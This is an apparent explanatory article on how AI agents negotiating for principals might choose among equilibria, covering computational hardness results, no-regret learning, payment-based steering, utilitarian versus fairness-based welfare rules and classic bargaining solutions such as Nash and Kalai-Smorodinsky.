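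The conditions matter more in Chicken, where mutual cooperation has the largest total, 6, but an agent that expected its partner to cooperate would defect. The best correlated equilibrium assigns a probability of one third to mutual cooperation and to each of the two outcomes in which exactly one agent defects. An agent told to cooperate then thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. It expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2 from obeying and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 from defecting, so it has no reason to disobey. The expected total is 5⅓, compared with 5 in the best Nash equilibrium.

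### Why the best Nash equilibrium is harder to find

If each agent has *n* actions, the program has *n*² unknowns and 2*n*(*n* − 1) obedience conditions. With 1,000 actions each, that is a million unknowns and about two million conditions, which is large but manageable.

In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently, so the probability *x*(BS) must equal the row agent's probability of B times the column agent's probability of S. This multiplies two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*, identify this independence requirement as what makes Nash equilibria hard to compute.

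Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that finding a Nash equilibrium with the greatest welfare is *NP-hard*, and Conitzer and Sandholm extended the result in 2008. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof turns a problem about networks into a game. A *clique* is a group of nodes that are all linked to one another, and finding the largest one in a network is NP-hard. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, give a version of the game in which each player either names a node or guesses which node the other will name. If both name nodes, each gets ½ when the nodes are linked, slightly more when they are the same, and nothing otherwise. A player who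 guesses correctly wins *k*/2 from the other.

If a player names one node with a probability much above 1/*k*, the other player can profit by guessing that node. In a high-welfare equilibrium, each player therefore spreads its choices over at least about *k* nodes. Their total payoff stays high only if those nodes are linked to one another, and the small bonus for matching pushes both players towards the same nodes. If the network has a clique of size *k*, the best equilibrium reveals one. The problem is hard only because the outcome must be an equilibrium. Without that requirement, the principals could look through the payoff table for the cell with the largest total.

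Finding *any* Nash equilibrium is a different problem. At least one always exists, so the only difficulty is locating it. This problem is *PPAD-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, and nobody knows of a polynomial-time algorithm for it either. An agent that finds one equilibrium may still be far from finding the best one.

### Games too large to write out

An agent that must choose among three replies in each of 20 situations has 3²⁰ complete strategies, or about 3.5 billion. A payoff table for two such agents would have more than 10¹⁹ cells. The linear program for the full table exists in principle but is too large to write down, so people describe games like this compactly, for example by listing the decision points.

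Two papers from late 2026 show that in some large games, it is hard to find even one correlated equilibrium. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies *polytope games*, in which linear inequalities define each player's set of strategies. It proves that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The part of the result that covers moderate precision assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but the paper does not rely on that proof.

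The same group's *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) shows that in some large games, where *d* numbers describe a strategy, learners may need a number of rounds exponential in *d* before they have little to gain from swapping one strategy for another. If players can consider only certain simple swaps, such as linear ones, algorithms can still find the resulting weaker equilibrium in polynomial time.

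Shared limits, such as a common budget or a road's capacity, also make equilibria hard to compute, because the strategies open to one player depend on what the others do. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that finding even one correlated equilibrium in this setting is PPAD-complete. Earlier work had shown that finding the best one is NP-hard. The table compares the two problems across several settings.

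| | Finding any equilibrium | Finding the one with the greatest welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash, two players, full payoff table** | PPAD-complete | NP-hard |
| **Correlated, full payoff table** | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| **Correlated, many players with few actions each, compact description** | Polynomial time in most standard cases | Usually NP-hard |
| **Correlated, games with a sequence of moves** | Open | NP-hard |
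| **Correlated, polytope games** | PPAD-complete | At least as hard |
| **Correlated, shared limits** | PPAD-complete | NP-hard |

Negotiations usually involve a sequence of moves, so the fourth row is probably the most relevant one for AI agents.

### What learning agents reach by themselves

Even if the principals can compute the best equilibrium, their agents may not learn to play it. An agent's *regret* is how much better it would have done by playing the best fixed action in every round, given what the other agent did. An agent is a *no-regret* learner if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Many common learning methods have this property, including one that gives more probability to actions that have led to good results so far.

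Low regret doesn't imply a good outcome. Suppose both agents in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky have settled on S. Neither has any regret, because switching alone would have given it a payoff of 0. They can therefore stay there forever with a total payoff of 4, although they would get 5 if both chose B.

When all the agents are no-regret learners, their average play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent does best to follow the mediator's plan if it has to decide before hearing its recommendation. This requirement is weaker than that of a correlated equilibrium, where the agent can decide after hearing it. For a game written out in full, a linear program again finds the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare.

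Anagnostides and colleagues (2024) asked how many rounds no-regret learners need to get close to the welfare-maximising coarse correlated equilibrium. The agents randomise independently in each round, so *T* rounds of play average out to a mixture of *T* pairs of independent strategies, which the researchers call *T-sparse*. If *T* is 1, a coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind is a Nash equilibrium, and finding the best one is NP-hard. If *T* is as large as the number of actions *n*, the mixture can represent any joint plan, and the linear program finds the best equilibrium.

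Nearly every case in between is hard. Finding an almost optimal *T*-sparse equilibrium to high precision is NP-hard even when *T* is as large as *n* raised to a fixed power below 1, such as *n*^0.99. Learners with realistic computing power therefore need roughly *n* rounds in the worst case, even if they have the full payoff table in advance and can coordinate every choice.

The paper also proves the same kind of hardness for maximising egalitarian welfare (the smaller of the two payoffs) or a single player's payoff. It also shows that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best possible welfare is NP-hard.

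How much this matters depends on what counts as an action. Two agents choosing among ten prices can easily play ten rounds, and need about that many to try each price once. But if an action is a complete negotiating strategy, the number of actions, *n*, could be 3.5 billion.

### Paying learners to change equilibrium

A mediator can move learners from one equilibrium to another by paying them. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026), the mediator watches the game and pays agents according to what they do. In the basic scheme, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plays its part of the target equilibrium gets a small bonus α, plus compensation of 1 if another agent departs from the target. An agent that departs gets no payment.

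Suppose the mediator wants the agents in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky to move from S to B. The largest payoff there is 4, so the compensation is 4. With a small bonus *a*, the game becomes:

| With payments | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4 + *a*, 1 + *a* | 4 + *a*, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 4 + *a* | 2, 2 |

B is now better for each agent whatever the other does, so both learn to play it. Once they do, the mediator stops paying compensation and owes only the bonus.

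A large bonus α is expensive, but with a small one the learners take longer to stop making mistakes, and each mistake can trigger compensation. If ε is the agents' average regret, the average payment is at most about α + ε/α, which is smallest when α is the square root of ε. With this choice, the average payment falls as *T*^(−1/4) for standard learners, whose average regret falls as *T*^(−1/2).

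Total payments still grow without limit. Ignoring constants, they would be about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and a million after 100 million rounds, while the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. In general, no fixed total budget is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove this with learners that leave a bad equilibrium whenever the payments on offer make it worthwhile, and only then. Such learners can collect the whole of any fixed budget and then return to the bad equilibrium.

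In games with a sequence of moves, the mediator may see only the moves agents actually make, not what they would have done in other situations. In that case, no fixed cap on individual payments works for every game. If the cap can grow over time, steering succeeds, but the average payment is guaranteed to fall only at the slower rate of *T*^(−1/8). If the target involves randomising, the mediator must also give advice. By sending private recommendations, it can steer agents to any correlated equilibrium, including the one the linear program selects.

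Zhang and colleagues tested steering in small versions of four games: three-player poker, a smuggling game with bribes, Battleship and a contest between two ride-sharing drivers. They computed a target in advance, let the agents learn for ten rounds without payments, and then started paying them. The agents reached the target in all four games. In most cases, a cap of 8 or less on individual payments was enough for them to reach the exact equilibrium. Higher caps worked faster but cost more.

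Players' gains and losses in poker always cancel out, so every outcome has the same total. In the poker test, Zhang and colleagues instead steered the agents towards the equilibrium that was best for player 1. A mediator can evidently use the same method to favour one principal, so the others have good reason to care who chooses the target.

Steering also relies on the agents being no-regret learners. A principal that dislikes the target might deploy a different kind of agent. If the column agent in the table always played S, the row agent would keep playing B, and the mediator would have to pay it 4 + *a* in every round. The column principal would get nothing, but the threat of doing this might persuade a mediator to choose another target.

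### When the owners pay each other

The money can also come from the agents themselves. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos let each owner choose a policy for how its agent pays other agents based on what happens in the game. The agents are again no-regret learners.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma shown earlier, learning agents end up defecting and get 1 each. If the first owner promises to pay the second agent slightly more than 1 whenever it cooperates, cooperating becomes the second agent's better choice whatever the first agent does, while the first agent still does better by defecting. The first owner then gets 4 and keeps almost 3 after the payment, and the second gets slightly more than 1. The total rises from 2 to 4, with nearly all of the gain going to the first owner, but mutual cooperation would have given 6.

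Kolumbus and colleagues prove that owners often have an incentive to make payments. If the outcome with the greatest welfare is a Nash equilibrium and the agents are not reaching it, at least one owner can profit by making payments that lead them there. These payments cost almost nothing in the long run, because the owner makes them only when an agent departs from that outcome.

An owner can even use payments to commit its own agent to an action. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the row owner could promise to pay the column agent 5 whenever the *row* agent plays S. The row agent would learn to avoid S, and the column agent would learn that B is its best reply. The row owner would rarely pay and would get 4 instead of 2, while the column owner's payoff would fall from 2 to 1.

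The column owner can defend itself by promising to return the 5 each time, which cancels the payment and restores the original game. Kolumbus and colleagues use this argument to prove that in any equilibrium between two owners choosing payment policies, neither is worse off than without payments. The row owner might instead have to share its gain, for example by paying 1 per round for B, which would leave the two owners with 3 and 2. With three or more owners, a payment between two of them can hurt a third that cannot cancel it.

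Outsiders can lose as well. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Kolumbus and colleagues describe a near-equilibrium in which the owner who values the item most has its agent pay the other agents a tiny amount to bid zero. The agent then wins and pays the seller nothing. This outcome maximises the bidders' joint welfare, but only because that total excludes the seller's losses.

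### What the hardness results mean for real agents

Finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient method can find it in every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This limit applies to very capable AI systems as much as to any other program. Developers of general-purpose agents therefore can't just specify a welfare function and expect the agents to always find its maximum. In hard games the agents will have to approximate, and two agents with the same welfare function could settle on different approximations. Their principals would therefore have to agree on a search method as well as a welfare function.

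But the proofs use games designed to hide a clique, and a deal over price and delivery date may look nothing like those games. If each side has a few hundred options, an ordinary computer can solve the linear program. Large games can also be manageable if each agent deals with only a few others. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) links two players whenever their actions jointly affect someone's payoff. It gives an algorithm that finds the greatest welfare available when no player can gain more than a set amount by deviating. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially only with the network's *treewidth*, which is low when the network is close to a tree. A long supply chain could therefore be easier to solve than a small market in which everyone affects everyone else.

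In some games, learners do fairly well without finding the best equilibrium. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, build on the idea of a *smooth* game. Let OPT be the greatest possible total payoff and W the current total. Imagine that each player in turn, acting alone, switches to its part of the best outcome, and add up what the switchers would get. The game is smooth if this sum is always at least λ·OPT − μ·W, for two fixed numbers λ and μ. In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so W is at least as large as the sum, and rearranging gives

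W ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · OPT.

The same guarantee holds for the average play of no-regret learners. Some models of traffic congestion are smooth. In some games, the guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of players grows. Anagnostides and Sandholm show that if the share approaches 100% quickly enough, certain learning methods also bring almost all the players close to a Nash equilibrium.

Repetition can also make the computation easier. By the folk theorem, two patient agents can sustain any average payoffs above their security values. Their principals can therefore replace all the obedience conditions with one condition per agent, that its average payoff exceeds its security value, which makes the problem a linear program again. For the two cars, the solution is the turn-taking described earlier. This method still requires a full payoff table, and better computing would not help anyone check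 whether the principals had filled it in truthfully.

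## Is the outcome with the largest total fair?

The outcome with the largest total may give one principal much less than the other. Even if the principals can compute that outcome and their agents can reach it, the principals still have to agree that they want it. Clifton and Riché regard the choice of welfare function as an ethical judgement for the principals, and they do not defend the sum as the right one.

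### How the largest total can leave one side with nothing

In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way. Clifton uses an asymmetric version in which player 1 has more to gain. If player 2 gives way, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. If player 1 gives way, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and players who meet repeatedly can split the rounds between the two outcomes in any proportion.

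| Who gives way | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always player 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Each in turn | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Player 1 in 12 rounds of every 19, player 2 in 7 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| Always player 1 | −1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Each time player 2 gives way instead of player 1, player 1 gains 6.5 and player 2 loses 3, so among these schedules the total is largest when player 2 gives way every time. But player 2 could have guaranteed itself −1 without any agreement by always giving way. The utilitarian rule leaves player 2 with only this security value, and player 1 gets all the benefit of the agreement. Taking turns would give each player half of its greatest possible gain over its security value, while the 12-to-7 schedule would give them equal payoffs.

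These schedules lie on a straight line, as does the whole frontier in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. On a straight line, the largest total is at one end rather than at a compromise between the two, unless the ends have equal totals, in which case every point on the line ties. A small change in the payoffs can therefore reverse the result. If S in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky gave payoffs of (2, 2.9), its total would be 4.9, and the agents would play B every time, for a total of 5. If S gave (2, 3.1), its total would be 5.1, and they would play S every time.

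Stastny and colleagues built a similar conflict into a version of the Coin Game. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid that contains a "Cooperation" coin and a "Disagreement" coin. They can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and one of them benefits more from it. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The total is largest if the agents always take the Cooperation coin. Under a welfare function that also values equality, the agent that benefits less may sometimes take a Disagreement coin without being punished, but an agent trained to enforce the largest total would treat that move as defection.

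Defenders of the sum usually reply that payoffs should measure how much an outcome matters to someone, so payoffs already reflect that an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Suppose B paid the two principals $400 and $100, while S paid them $200 each. B has the larger total in dollars. But if doubling a principal's money always adds the same amount to its payoff, B and S have the same total payoff, because moving from S to B doubles one principal's money and halves the other's.

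This is a good reply when the loser is a person with little money. It is weaker when both sides are large companies, because an extra dollar of profit is worth about the same to them in either outcome. It also does not help a principal in player 2's position, whose payoffs may already account for all of this.

### Adding payoffs requires a common unit

A payoff in game theory usually represents a preference, and preferences have no unit. The column principal's payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky are 0 for a mismatch, 1 for B and 2 for S. These numbers mean that it prefers S to B and B to a mismatch, and that it would be equally happy with B for certain or an even chance of S or a mismatch. Payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 describe the same preferences, since 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. The column principal's choices could not show which set of numbers is correct.

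The utilitarian rule nevertheless treats them differently. With the original numbers, the totals are 5 for B and 4 for S, so the rule selects B. If the column principal's payoffs are multiplied by five, the totals are 9 and 12, and the rule selects S. It selects S whenever the multiplier is greater than 2.

This gives each principal a reason to exaggerate. If the column principal multiplies its payoffs by 5, the row principal can multiply its own by 10, which makes the totals 45 and 30 and gives B the largest total again. Neither has a reason to stop there. This kind of exaggeration is harder to detect than the earlier lie, in which the column principal overstated only the value of S. Someone could expose that lie by watching how the principal chooses between gambles. If a principal multiplies all its payoffs by 5, its choices will still be consistent with its reported payoffs, and it is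 not even clear that it has lied.

Developers can create the same problem without meaning to. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 5 does not change which behaviour is best for it, so two developers may pick different scales for convenience. The sum then favours one principal.

Measuring payoffs in money is a partial solution. Two companies that care only about profit can add up their payoffs in dollars, and neither can inflate its own without falsifying its figures. But the same $1 million loss may be trivial for one company and bankrupt the other. Many principals also want things that have no price.

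### Giving every principal the same scale

Under *relative utilitarianism*, each principal's worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, and the agents maximise the sum of these rescaled payoffs. Multiplying all of a principal's payoffs by 5 then has no effect. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, rescaling divides the row principal's payoffs by 4 and the column principal's by 2.

| | Row principal | Column principal | Total |
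|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **S** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

B and S tie, as does every coin toss between them, so the principals still have to choose. In most games, though, the rule picks one outcome, and it has some theoretical support. Standard axioms lead to relative utilitarianism if a rule also meets two conditions about chance. It must not drop an option merely because the principals become able to randomise, and if it selects two options, it must also select every random mixture of them.

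Rescaling makes the result depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the principals could also go to a third concert, worth 0 to the row principal and 4 to the column principal. The column principal's best payoff is now 4, so its rescaled payoffs are 0.25 for B and 0.5 for S. The totals become 1.25 for B, 1 for S and 1 for the third concert. The rule selects B, which leaves the column principal worse off than S would, because that principal's favourite is a concert the agents will not choose.

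A principal can still gain by lying. In the original game, the column principal could claim that B is no better for it than a mismatch. B's total would then fall to 1, and the rule would select S.

Another objection is that a principal with almost nothing at stake counts as much as one with a lot at stake. If one company gains $1,000 from getting its preferred delivery date and the other gains $1 million, each company's preferred date still counts as 1 for that company.

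This matters less if the companies negotiate over several issues at once. Suppose a buyer and a supplier disagree about the delivery date and the packaging. Getting its way is worth 9 to the buyer on the date and 1 on the packaging, and the reverse is true for the supplier. If they rescale each issue separately, both issues tie, so they toss a coin for each and get 5 on average. If they rescale the whole deal instead, the largest total comes from letting the buyer choose the date and the supplier the packaging, and each gets 9. Each company gives way on the issue it cares little about in return for getting its way on the other.

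### What an equilibrium guarantees the loser

The principal that does worse under the utilitarian rule may refuse to deploy an agent that follows it. Choosing only among equilibria prevents some of these refusals, because each principal then gets at least its security value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other agents do.

The player who does worse under the outcome with the largest total may get little more than its security value, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Clifton and Riché require that punishment be worse for a player than the welfare-maximising outcome. This condition holds in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the column principal gets 1 from the welfare-maximising outcome, B, and has a security value of 2/3. It fails in Clifton's version of Chicken, where player 2 gets only its security value. It is still an equilibrium for player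 2 to always give way, because standing firm against a player who never yields would be worse for player 2.

Player 2 might also be able to avoid player 1 altogether. If staying away would give it 0, that would be better than accepting −1 in every round. An equilibrium protects player 2 from this loss only if the game includes staying away as an option.

A principal may also refuse in the hope of better terms. Suppose the column principal can accept B, worth 1, or hold out for S. If it holds out, it gets 2 if the row principal gives way and 0 if their choices don't match. It should expect to gain by holding out if it thinks the row principal is more than 50% likely to give way. If the alternative were a fair coin toss between B and S, worth 1.5 on average, it would have to think that chance was above 75%.

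The row principal faces the same threshold with a fair coin, since it would give up an average of 3 for a chance of 4. Weighting the coin towards either side would lower the other side's threshold, so a fair coin best discourages whichever principal is more tempted to hold out. Multiplying a principal's payoffs by a constant doesn't change its threshold, so this argument for compromise avoids the problem of units.

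### Harsanyi's arguments for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave two well-known arguments for the sum in the 1950s. His *aggregation theorem* concerns a judge who ranks outcomes on behalf of a group. Harsanyi assumed that the judge and all the members rank gambles by their expected payoffs, and that the judge is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the judge must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the members' payoffs.

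A fair coin toss between two outcomes gives each member the average of its two payoffs, and the judge must score the toss as the average of its own two scores. The same holds for any biased coin, with weighted averages, so the judge's score must change linearly with the members' payoffs, which makes it a weighted sum.

Multiplying the payoffs breaks this pattern. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, B and S both have a product of 4, but a fair coin toss between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. Harsanyi's judge would find it strange to prefer the toss to both B and S, since the toss must end in one of them.

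In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a coin toss can be fairer than either of its results. In the symmetric version of the game, B gives the principals (3, 2) and S gives them (2, 3). The total is 5 for B, for S and for any coin toss between them, so a utilitarian judge would accept the agents playing B every time. But a fair toss, he argued, gives both principals a chance of their preferred outcome, which seems a good reason to choose it. Principals who agree with Diamond reject one of the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem gives them no reason to abandon his view.

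The theorem also leaves the weights open, so it supports some weighted sum but not necessarily the plain sum. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the judge selects B if the column principal's payoffs have less than twice the weight of the row principal's, and S if they have more than twice the weight. Two companies with separate agents have no common judge unless they appoint one, and they would then still have to agree on the weights.

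Part of the argument works without a judge. Suppose two principals decide in advance how their agents will handle many future encounters, and they can choose between plans at random. If no other plan would be better for both, their plan must maximise some weighted sum of their gains, with the same weights in every encounter. Otherwise, the first principal might be able to give up 1 in one encounter so that the second gains 3, while the second could give up 1 in another so that the first gains 3. Both would be 2 better off if they made both changes. This is a strong reason not to insist on dividing every deal equally, although the principals could still choose weights that divide the overall gains equally.

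In Harsanyi's other argument, an *impartial observer* has an equal chance of being either principal. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the observer expects (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 from B and 2 from S, so prefers B. With equal chances, the option with the largest total always has the largest expected payoff.

The philosopher John Rawls thought instead that people who do not know their place in society should make the worst position as good as possible, because they have no basis for assigning probabilities and may have to live with the result permanently. An observer who followed this reasoning would choose S, where neither principal gets less than 2.

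The observer must also imagine having each principal's preferences, and then compare how much an outcome matters to one with how much it matters to the other. The argument works only if this comparison is possible, and the objection about units is that it isn't. In practice, principals also usually know which side they are on. The column principal can agree that an impartial observer would choose B and still see no reason to accept 1 instead of 2.

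### When each principal could be on either side

Sometimes principals really do not know which side they will be on. In 2023, Dave de Jonge argued that a purely self-interested agent should usually favour the largest sum if it is equally likely to play either side. Suppose a trading company uses one agent to buy and sell the same goods, and its counterparts follow the same rule. If an outcome gives *a* to one side and *b* to the other, the company's expected gain is (*a* + *b*)/2, which is highest when the total is largest.

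This argument avoids the problem of units, because both *a* and *b* measure how much the outcome matters to the same company. It also requires no concern for anyone else. But it depends on the company changing sides often enough. If a principal is on the row side with probability *r* in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, it expects

4*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 3*r*

from a rule that selects B, and 2 from a rule that selects S. It prefers B only if *r* is above one third. A supermarket chain that always buys from its suppliers and never sells to them has no self-interested reason to adopt a rule that favours sellers.

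A developer whose model represents both buyers and sellers, as in Project Deal, is closer to de Jonge's assumption. The developer might well want to maximise the total value of all the deals, but a customer who only sells would want an agent that gets a good price.

Even when sides are assigned at random, a principal needs many encounters before its gains and losses even out. Suppose it plays asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with new partners, is equally likely to be on either side each time, and everyone plays B. It gets 2.5 on average, whereas it would always get 2 if everyone played S. After 4 encounters, there is a 31% chance that it has averaged less than 2. After 100, the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

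This calculation assumes that all the encounters have similar stakes and that the principal can survive an early run of losses. If one deal is worth more than all the others combined, the others cannot make up for losing it. A principal that has done badly may also suspect that it will keep losing, and withdraw before later gains can offset its losses.

### How much does a fairer rule cost?

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the *price of fairness* in 2011. It is the share of the largest possible total that a group loses by choosing a fair outcome instead. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a fair coin toss gives a total of 4.5 instead of 5, so the price of fairness is 10%. Always playing S gives a total of 4, so the price is 20%.

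They studied two kinds of fairness. *Max-min fairness* makes the smallest payoff as large as possible. *Proportional fairness* selects an outcome from which any move would cause percentage losses that add up to at least as much as the percentage gains. With payoffs measured from zero, this outcome also has the largest product. If all *n* parties have the same best possible payoff, the price of proportional fairness is at most

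1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n*,

and the price of max-min fairness is at most

1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

| Number of parties | Limit for proportional fairness | Limit for max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

These are worst cases, and some are slightly too pessimistic. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), earlier work verified the limit for proportional fairness only when the number of parties is a square, such as 4 or 9. An earlier version of that paper, *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024), gives exact limits for any number of parties, whether or not their best payoffs are equal.

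For two parties with equal best payoffs, proportional fairness loses the most total payoff when the frontier is a straight line from (0, 1) to about (1, 0.27). The utilitarian rule selects (1, 0.27), with a total of 1.27. Proportional fairness selects about (0.68, 0.50), with a total of 1.18, which is 7% less. Two principals who have put their payoffs on the same scale therefore give up little by choosing the fairer rule. In a large group, the loss can be much greater, because helping the worst-off member may use up resources that would have done far more for the others.

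Losses can also be much larger when the principals' best payoffs differ. Suppose one principal can get up to 100, the other can get up to 1, and the frontier is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 1). Max-min fairness gives each about 0.99 and loses 98% of the largest total. But if the principals first rescale their payoffs to run from 0 to 1, every point on the frontier has a total of 1, so max-min fairness loses nothing. The choice of zero also matters. In Clifton's version of Chicken, taking turns loses 44% of the largest total, but only 27% if the players measure gains from their security values. These percentages mean little unless the principals already accept the units, so they should not persuade a principal that rejects the sum because the units are arbitrary.

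The price of fairness also doesn't account for the possibility that a principal will reject a deal it considers unfair. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In experiments, many people turn down small shares. If the column principal in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky refused B more than one time in ten, leaving both principals with 0, proposing B would give an average total below 4.5. A fair coin toss that both principals always accepted would then be better even by the utilitarian standard.

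## Which other bargaining rules have been proposed, and what does each select?

A principal that rejects the largest sum still has to propose an alternative. Economists have developed many rules for choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, and four of the best known are the *Nash bargaining solution*, the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, the *egalitarian rule* and the *equal-loss rule*. The Nash bargaining solution is a way to choose among deals and is separate from the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash also devised.

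The two principals' payoffs from a deal are *u*₁ and *u*₂, and their payoffs at the disagreement point are *d*₁ and *d*₂. The disagreement point partly depends on what each side can threaten, but it is a fixed input to these rules. Each principal's best payoff, *b*₁ or *b*₂, is the most it could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point.

| Rule | What it selects |
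|---|---|
| **Nash (1950)** | The deal with the largest product (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂) |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky (1975)** | The efficient deal where (*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*b*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*b*₂ − *d*₂) |
| **Egalitarian (Kalai, 1977)** | The efficient deal where the smaller of *u*₁ − *d*₁ and *u*₂ − *d*₂ is as large as possible |
| **Equal-loss (Chun, 1988)** | The deal where the larger of *b*₁ − *u*₁ and *b*₂ − *u*₂ is as small as possible |

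Like proportional fairness, the Nash rule compares percentage gains with percentage losses. Suppose each principal gains 10 from a deal, and changing it would raise one gain by 20%, to 12, and lower the other by 10%, to 9. The product of the gains would rise from 100 to 108, so the rule favours the change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each principal the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. The egalitarian rule makes the gains themselves equal. The equal-loss rule starts from both principals getting their best payoffs, which is usually impossible, and has each give up the same amount.

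If a seller will accept no less than $30, a buyer will pay no more than $70, and both care only about money, all four rules select a price of $50. The utilitarian rule doesn't single out a price, because every price in that range gives a total gain of $40. The four rules select different outcomes when the deal is lopsided.

### Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, if the agents follow a shared coin that selects B with probability *p*, the row principal gets 2 + 2*p* and the column principal gets 2 − *p*. Their best payoffs are 4 and 2, respectively, and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

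| Rule | How it fixes *p* | *p* | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Largest total, 4 + *p* | 1 | (4, 1) |
| **Equal-loss** | 2 − 2*p* = *p* | 2/3 | (3.33, 1.33) |
| **Nash** | Largest product, (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | (2 + 2*p*)/4 = (2 − *p*)/2 | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |
| **Egalitarian** | Largest smaller payoff, 2 − *p* | 0 | (2, 2) |

Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agree here because rescaling the payoffs makes the game symmetric. Dividing the row principal's payoffs by 3 and the column principal's by 1.5 gives (4/3, 2/3) for B and (2/3, 4/3) for S. Any rule that selects a single efficient outcome, treats the principals alike and ignores the scale of their payoffs must therefore select the fair coin. Principals who accept these conditions can settle this game without choosing between the two rules.

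### Dividing a pie with a cautious partner

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes two parties who divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. One party is neutral about risk, and its payoff is its share, *x*. The other is cautious, and its payoff is √(1 − *x*). The cautious party values a guaranteed quarter of the pie as much as an even chance of the whole pie, since √(1/4) = 1/2.

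The utilitarian rule maximises *x* + √(1 − *x*), which gives the neutral party 3/4 of the pie. The Nash rule maximises *x*√(1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so the neutral party gets 2/3. Both parties' best payoff is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and equal-loss rules all make the two payoffs equal. Then *x* = √(1 − *x*), or *x*² + *x* − 1 = 0, so the neutral party gets 0.618.

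The cautious party gets less than half under every rule. Under the Nash rule, this is because a small slice already gives it much of its possible payoff, so a larger slice adds little in percentage terms. A principal might therefore gain by deploying an agent that acts less cautious than the principal is.

Doubling the cautious party's payoffs, to 2√(1 − *x*), leaves its preferences unchanged, but three of the five rules then divide the pie differently.

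| Rule | Neutral party's share | Share after doubling the other party's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.75 | 0 |
| **Nash** | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| **Egalitarian** | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| **Equal-loss** | 0.618 | 0.464 |

The equal-loss rule, like the utilitarian rule, rewards the cautious party for inflating its payoffs. Under the egalitarian rule, the cautious party benefits from shrinking its payoffs, because it then seems to need more of the pie to reach the same gain. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules remove both incentives, because rescaling a party's payoffs does not change the outcome they select. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* wrongly states that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule lacks this invariance to scale. Doubling a party's payoffs also doubles its best possible gain, so the fraction that the rule compares does not change.

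Scale can matter a lot in real data. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats groups of people who must share one predictive model as parties to a bargain. In one test, the model predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages. The disagreement point was a simple model that ignored age. Age was about ten times more useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers than those of white workers. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gave each group 57% of its possible improvement. The equal-loss rule gave non-white workers 82% of theirs and left white workers with worse predictions than the simple model's.

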